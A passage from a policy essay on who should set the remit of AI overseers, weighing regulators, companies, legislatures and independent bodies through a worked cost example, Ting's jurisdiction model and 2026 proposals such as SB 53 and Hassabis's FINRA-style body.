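An official who is blamed for harm but doesn't pay for the review makes the opposite mistake. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the review would be worth $150,000, less than it costs, but the official would order it anyway.

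| Chance that the risk is serious | Value of a review | Value minus cost | Share of the public's loss the company must bear before it gains from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150,000 | −$350,000 | It never gains |
| 0.33% (1 in 300) | $500,000 | $0 | All of it |
| 2% | $3 million | $2.5 million | One-sixth |
| 10% | $15 million | $14.5 million | One-thirtieth |

The last column shows that a company can have a financial reason to include a risk if it expects to pay for enough of the harm through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If the chance of harm is 2 percent, a company that expects to pay for a tenth of the loss values the review at only $300,000, so it excludes the risk.

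Fear of blame can lead officials to include too little as well as too much. If the public blames an overseer only for risks within its remit, its safest choice is to declare that a risk is someone else's responsibility.

The right decision also depends on whether the chance is 2 percent or 0.1 percent. The company's engineers can probably estimate it best, but their employer benefits from a lower estimate.

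### Letting the overseer decide

The argument for the overseer has four premises:

1. Whether a new risk belongs in a remit depends partly on technical facts that change quickly.
2. The overseer learns those facts sooner than a legislature or a court does.
3. It can rule within days.
4. It will use this freedom for the purpose its founders gave it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with this kind of freedom in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The body would choose and regularly update the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. It would test those models for cyber and biological dangers and in "other high-risk domains", so it would also have considerable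 control over which risks it covered.

The premise about purpose is the weakest. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) describes a trade-off between using an agency's expertise and letting it serve its own interests. A legislature might reasonably accept some self-interest, because courts know less about the subject and writing every detail into the statute takes a lot of work. Gersen also finds mixed evidence that agencies try to expand, and notes that some claim too little power. A court therefore can't correct for self-interest just by assuming that every agency wants a larger remit.

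An overseer's expertise may also come from the companies it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Under Hassabis's plan, the labs would help develop the first tests, though the body would later write its own.

### Letting the company decide

A company can make a similar argument from knowledge and speed:

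1. A developer usually discovers what a new model can do before anyone else.
2. It can start examining a new risk without waiting for permission.
3. It pays for unnecessary reviews, so it has a reason to avoid them.
4. Serious harm would cost it enough that it will include the risks that matter.

The last premise often fails, as the voice example shows. It is least reliable for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it can afford, however large its share of the responsibility.

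A strong internal overseer might correct this, but few companies document one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent, and no other developer scored above 25 percent. These scores measure what companies have written down, so some may have better arrangements in practice. Having a committee also has limits, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell how its committee interprets "safety and security".

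The company's knowledge is a good reason to make it disclose what it finds, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether anyone else may investigate.

### Letting the legislature or government decide

The case for the legislature depends on democratic authority:

1. A remit determines whose harms get attention and who pays to prevent them.
2. These are choices about values as well as facts.
3. People whom the public can vote out should make such choices.
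4. They can describe the remit well enough, and correct it in time.

The problems with having legislatures set the boundary are speed and knowledge. SB 53, for example, doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and correcting that takes another bill. Delegating the details doesn't guarantee speed either. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring reports of serious cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Four years later, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the definition of an incident that operators must report still wasn't settled.

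Ministers can act faster than legislatures, but their decisions have less democratic authority when no legislature votes on them. Ministers can also narrow a remit, as Kyle did with bias, as quickly as they can widen it.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three of the proposals now before Congress for a stronger federal overseer: the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. How much a future Commerce Secretary could change the regulator's remit would depend on how much of it Congress wrote into the statute.

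In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator whose mandate includes licensing developers that exceed set thresholds for computation and capability, and prohibiting named capabilities such as autonomous self-improvement. Such a mandate would leave less room for argument than a duty to keep AI "safe", but someone would have to update the thresholds and the list of prohibited capabilities.

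### Letting an independent third party decide

The fourth argument starts from the conflicts of interest in the voice example:

1. Whoever rules on a doubtful risk should neither pay for the review nor take the blame for the harm.
2. The company pays, and the overseer and its ministers may take the blame.
3. An outside body can acquire the knowledge it needs.
4. It can do so without depending on the companies.

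The fourth premise is hard to satisfy. Hassabis expects the money for the proposed standards body to come mostly from industry, because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Their proposal would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from neutral sources could fund the work of defining "safe".

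They also argue that such a body would lose public trust if it tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They recommend seats for public interest groups, which would help. But neutral experts have no special authority to decide whether privacy matters more than cybersecurity.

Industry leaders mostly want a narrow remit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that leading AI executives agreed on covering only the small class of models that could create catastrophic or strategic risks, but disagreed about whether the government should have the final word. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis preferred the FINRA model. Their agreement on scope is weak evidence that a narrow remit is right, because it is also cheaper for them.

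The White House has considered an independent regulator too. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, with AI and Wall Street firms helping to set standards. A draft executive order later stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Gadinis (2026) still argued for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

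Hashim and colleagues report that by December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Even independent auditors can leave the boundary where the company set it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its criticism of OpenAI's federal blueprint, notes that the proposed annual audit would test whether a company follows its own framework. Such an auditor would not check whether the framework had left out an important risk.

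*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a more modest body that would read companies' answers about who controls their AI and publish a judgement on whether those answers are sound. It would not regulate companies or test models. If no laboratory or fund took part within two years, it would dissolve and announce why. The body could embarrass a company that had left nobody responsible for a risk, but it couldn't make anyone take responsibility.

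### Dividing the decision

Writing a remit, interpreting it and reviewing the interpretation are separate jobs, so no single candidate has to do all three. The legislature has the best claim to choose the overseer's purpose, the kinds of harm it covers and the limits of its powers. The overseer can then make the first ruling on a doubtful case, under the principle of competence-competence. The company should have to supply what it knows, including its estimate of the risk. A court or another independent reviewer should make the final ruling, and should hear complaints that the overseer did too little as well as that it did too much.

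In the voice example, the overseer could order the $500,000 review straight away. The company could challenge the order, but it couldn't stop the review just by saying the risk was out of scope. If the overseer declined to act, a consumer group could challenge that decision.

Under this division, allowing challenges to refusals could overwhelm a small overseer with complaints, so the reviewer would need to dismiss weak ones quickly. The division also does not help people in a country whose legislature has not created an overseer.

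### Ting's model of assigning tasks

A legislature that wants two risks covered still has to decide whether to assign both to one agency or split them between two. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models this choice for two tasks. The legislature sets budgets in advance and can promise rewards for success, such as lighter supervision. It sees whether each task succeeds, but not how an agency divided its effort.

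In the model, an agency chooses its chance of success on each task. The cost rises with the square of that chance, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost. The legislature values each success at 1, while an agency may value it more or less.

Suppose one task is testing whether AI models help with weapons, the other is testing them for bias, and the two tasks are equally difficult. An institute values success on weapons at 1.5 and on bias at 0.25. With a single limited budget and no rewards, it will choose a chance of success on weapons six times as high as on bias, which means spending 36 times as much on weapons. The legislature would prefer to spend the same on both. If each task had its own agency, the weapons agency could not spend the bias agency's money.

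Ting proves that separate agencies are at least as good for the legislature as a single agency if the agency values either task at least as much as the legislature does. If the agency values both tasks less, a single agency is at least as good and usually better, because the legislature can offer it a bonus for succeeding at both, which gives it a reason to work harder on each. The legislature can't link the rewards this way when two agencies each handle only one task.

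Ting applies this to American military aircraft. The Air Force has traditionally preferred to attack distant targets, so it might neglect ground troops if it alone were responsible for supporting them. The Army and Marines care more about that support because their own troops need it. Ting offers this as an illustration and leaves systematic tests to later research.

The model gives a legislature reason not to simply add bias to the remit of an institute that cares mainly about weapons. A protected budget within the institute might work, but Ting notes that agencies often find ways around spending rules. But Ting deliberately leaves out the savings from doing related work together. These could be large for AI, because two agencies would each need access to the same AI models and staff who know how to test them.

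A legislature also can't use the model to decide which risks to exclude, because the model assumes that someone must carry out every task. According to Gersen's summary of Ting's further work, giving the same task to more than one agency tends to help when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's. When their aims are close to the legislature's, each agency may leave the work to the other.

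### Closed and open lists of risks

A closed list limits an overseer to the risks on it, while an open list lets the overseer or the company add others. SB 53's list of catastrophic causes is closed. Europe's Code of Practice lists four risks and adds a duty to identify others.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a list of four risks in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is addressed mainly to the US government: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Anthropic expects that the list may need to change. It proposes an annual review of the criteria for which developers are covered, but not of the risks, although it allows that an agency's rules could play a broader role.

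Neither kind of list has a strong record. SB 53's definitions mostly did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Europe's open duty has not visibly led companies to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. A long list can also achieve little if it creates no binding duties. Schwab and colleagues found that Britain names risks more comprehensively than any other jurisdiction they studied outside the EU framework, but only in recommendations.

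A sensible compromise is to let the overseer ask about risks that aren't on its list, but issue fines only for those that are. The overseer could then ask about the voice model even if nobody had foreseen that risk, and the company would not be fined for failing to guess that the law covered it.

### Acting before a court has ruled

Under provisional jurisdiction, an overseer can act on a disputed matter until an outside body decides whether the overseer had the power to do so. Arbitral tribunals in many countries can already do this.

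In one option Anthropic suggests for AI, an agency would normally have to sue before it could restrict a model. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is only a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how courts or companies would respond.

OpenAI's blueprint has almost the opposite default. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends a limited extension instead, in case the evaluator is overloaded. But a company could also cause the evaluator to miss its deadline by disputing whether it had jurisdiction.

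The case for provisional power is strongest when a mistaken order would do little harm. Handing over test results for the voice model might cost a few thousand dollars, while a month's delay to its release could cost millions. An overseer should therefore need much stronger grounds to stop a release than to demand documents.

### Giving notice and naming a recipient

Advance notice lets people object before a remit changes. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes its safety committee's authority. American agencies generally have to publish proposed binding rules, invite comments and explain their final decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for omitting this process even though the requirements on companies would keep changing.

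Notice is much less useful after the decision, which is when Parliament received Kyle's explanation about bias. An overseer can also quietly reinterpret its remit without triggering a duty to give notice. It could reduce this problem by regularly publishing a list of the matters it declined as outside its remit.

One option is to require whoever excludes a risk to name the body that will deal with it. OpenAI's blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, and the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint doesn't say who would cover them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that any narrow British law on AI safety should be openly presented as only one part of the action needed, though this alone wouldn't make anyone responsible for the other risks.

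Taiwan may have come closest to a standing rule. According to Schwab and colleagues, its 2026 risk framework gives the authorities for each sector a continuing mandate to classify AI risks across fifteen domains. That settles who should consider a risk, but classifying a risk is easier than reducing it. The body assigned a risk can also be a poor substitute, like the programmes Kyle chose for bias. A useful rule would require that body to confirm that it has the power, access and money to do the job.

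Gersen suggests that a legislature might deliberately leave some boundaries unclear so that agencies build expertise and compete for the work. However, agencies could rush to claim popular subjects. The approach is also unlikely to help with risks inside AI companies, because an agency without access to the models would struggle to compete.

### Scheduled outside review

With fixed review dates, nobody has to wait for a disaster to reconsider an overseer's remit. California reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but the review leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk. In Europe, the AI Office will review the Code, but that is not really an outside review because the Office also enforces the rules. Neither arrangement has a track record yet.

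A reviewer should examine the risks an overseer excluded as well as those it accepted. Suppose an overseer excluded 300 risks like the voice model in a year, believing each had a 0.1 percent chance of being serious. If six turned out to be serious, the true chance was probably closer to 2 percent. On the figures in the example, reviewing all 300 would have saved the public about $750 million more than it cost the companies.
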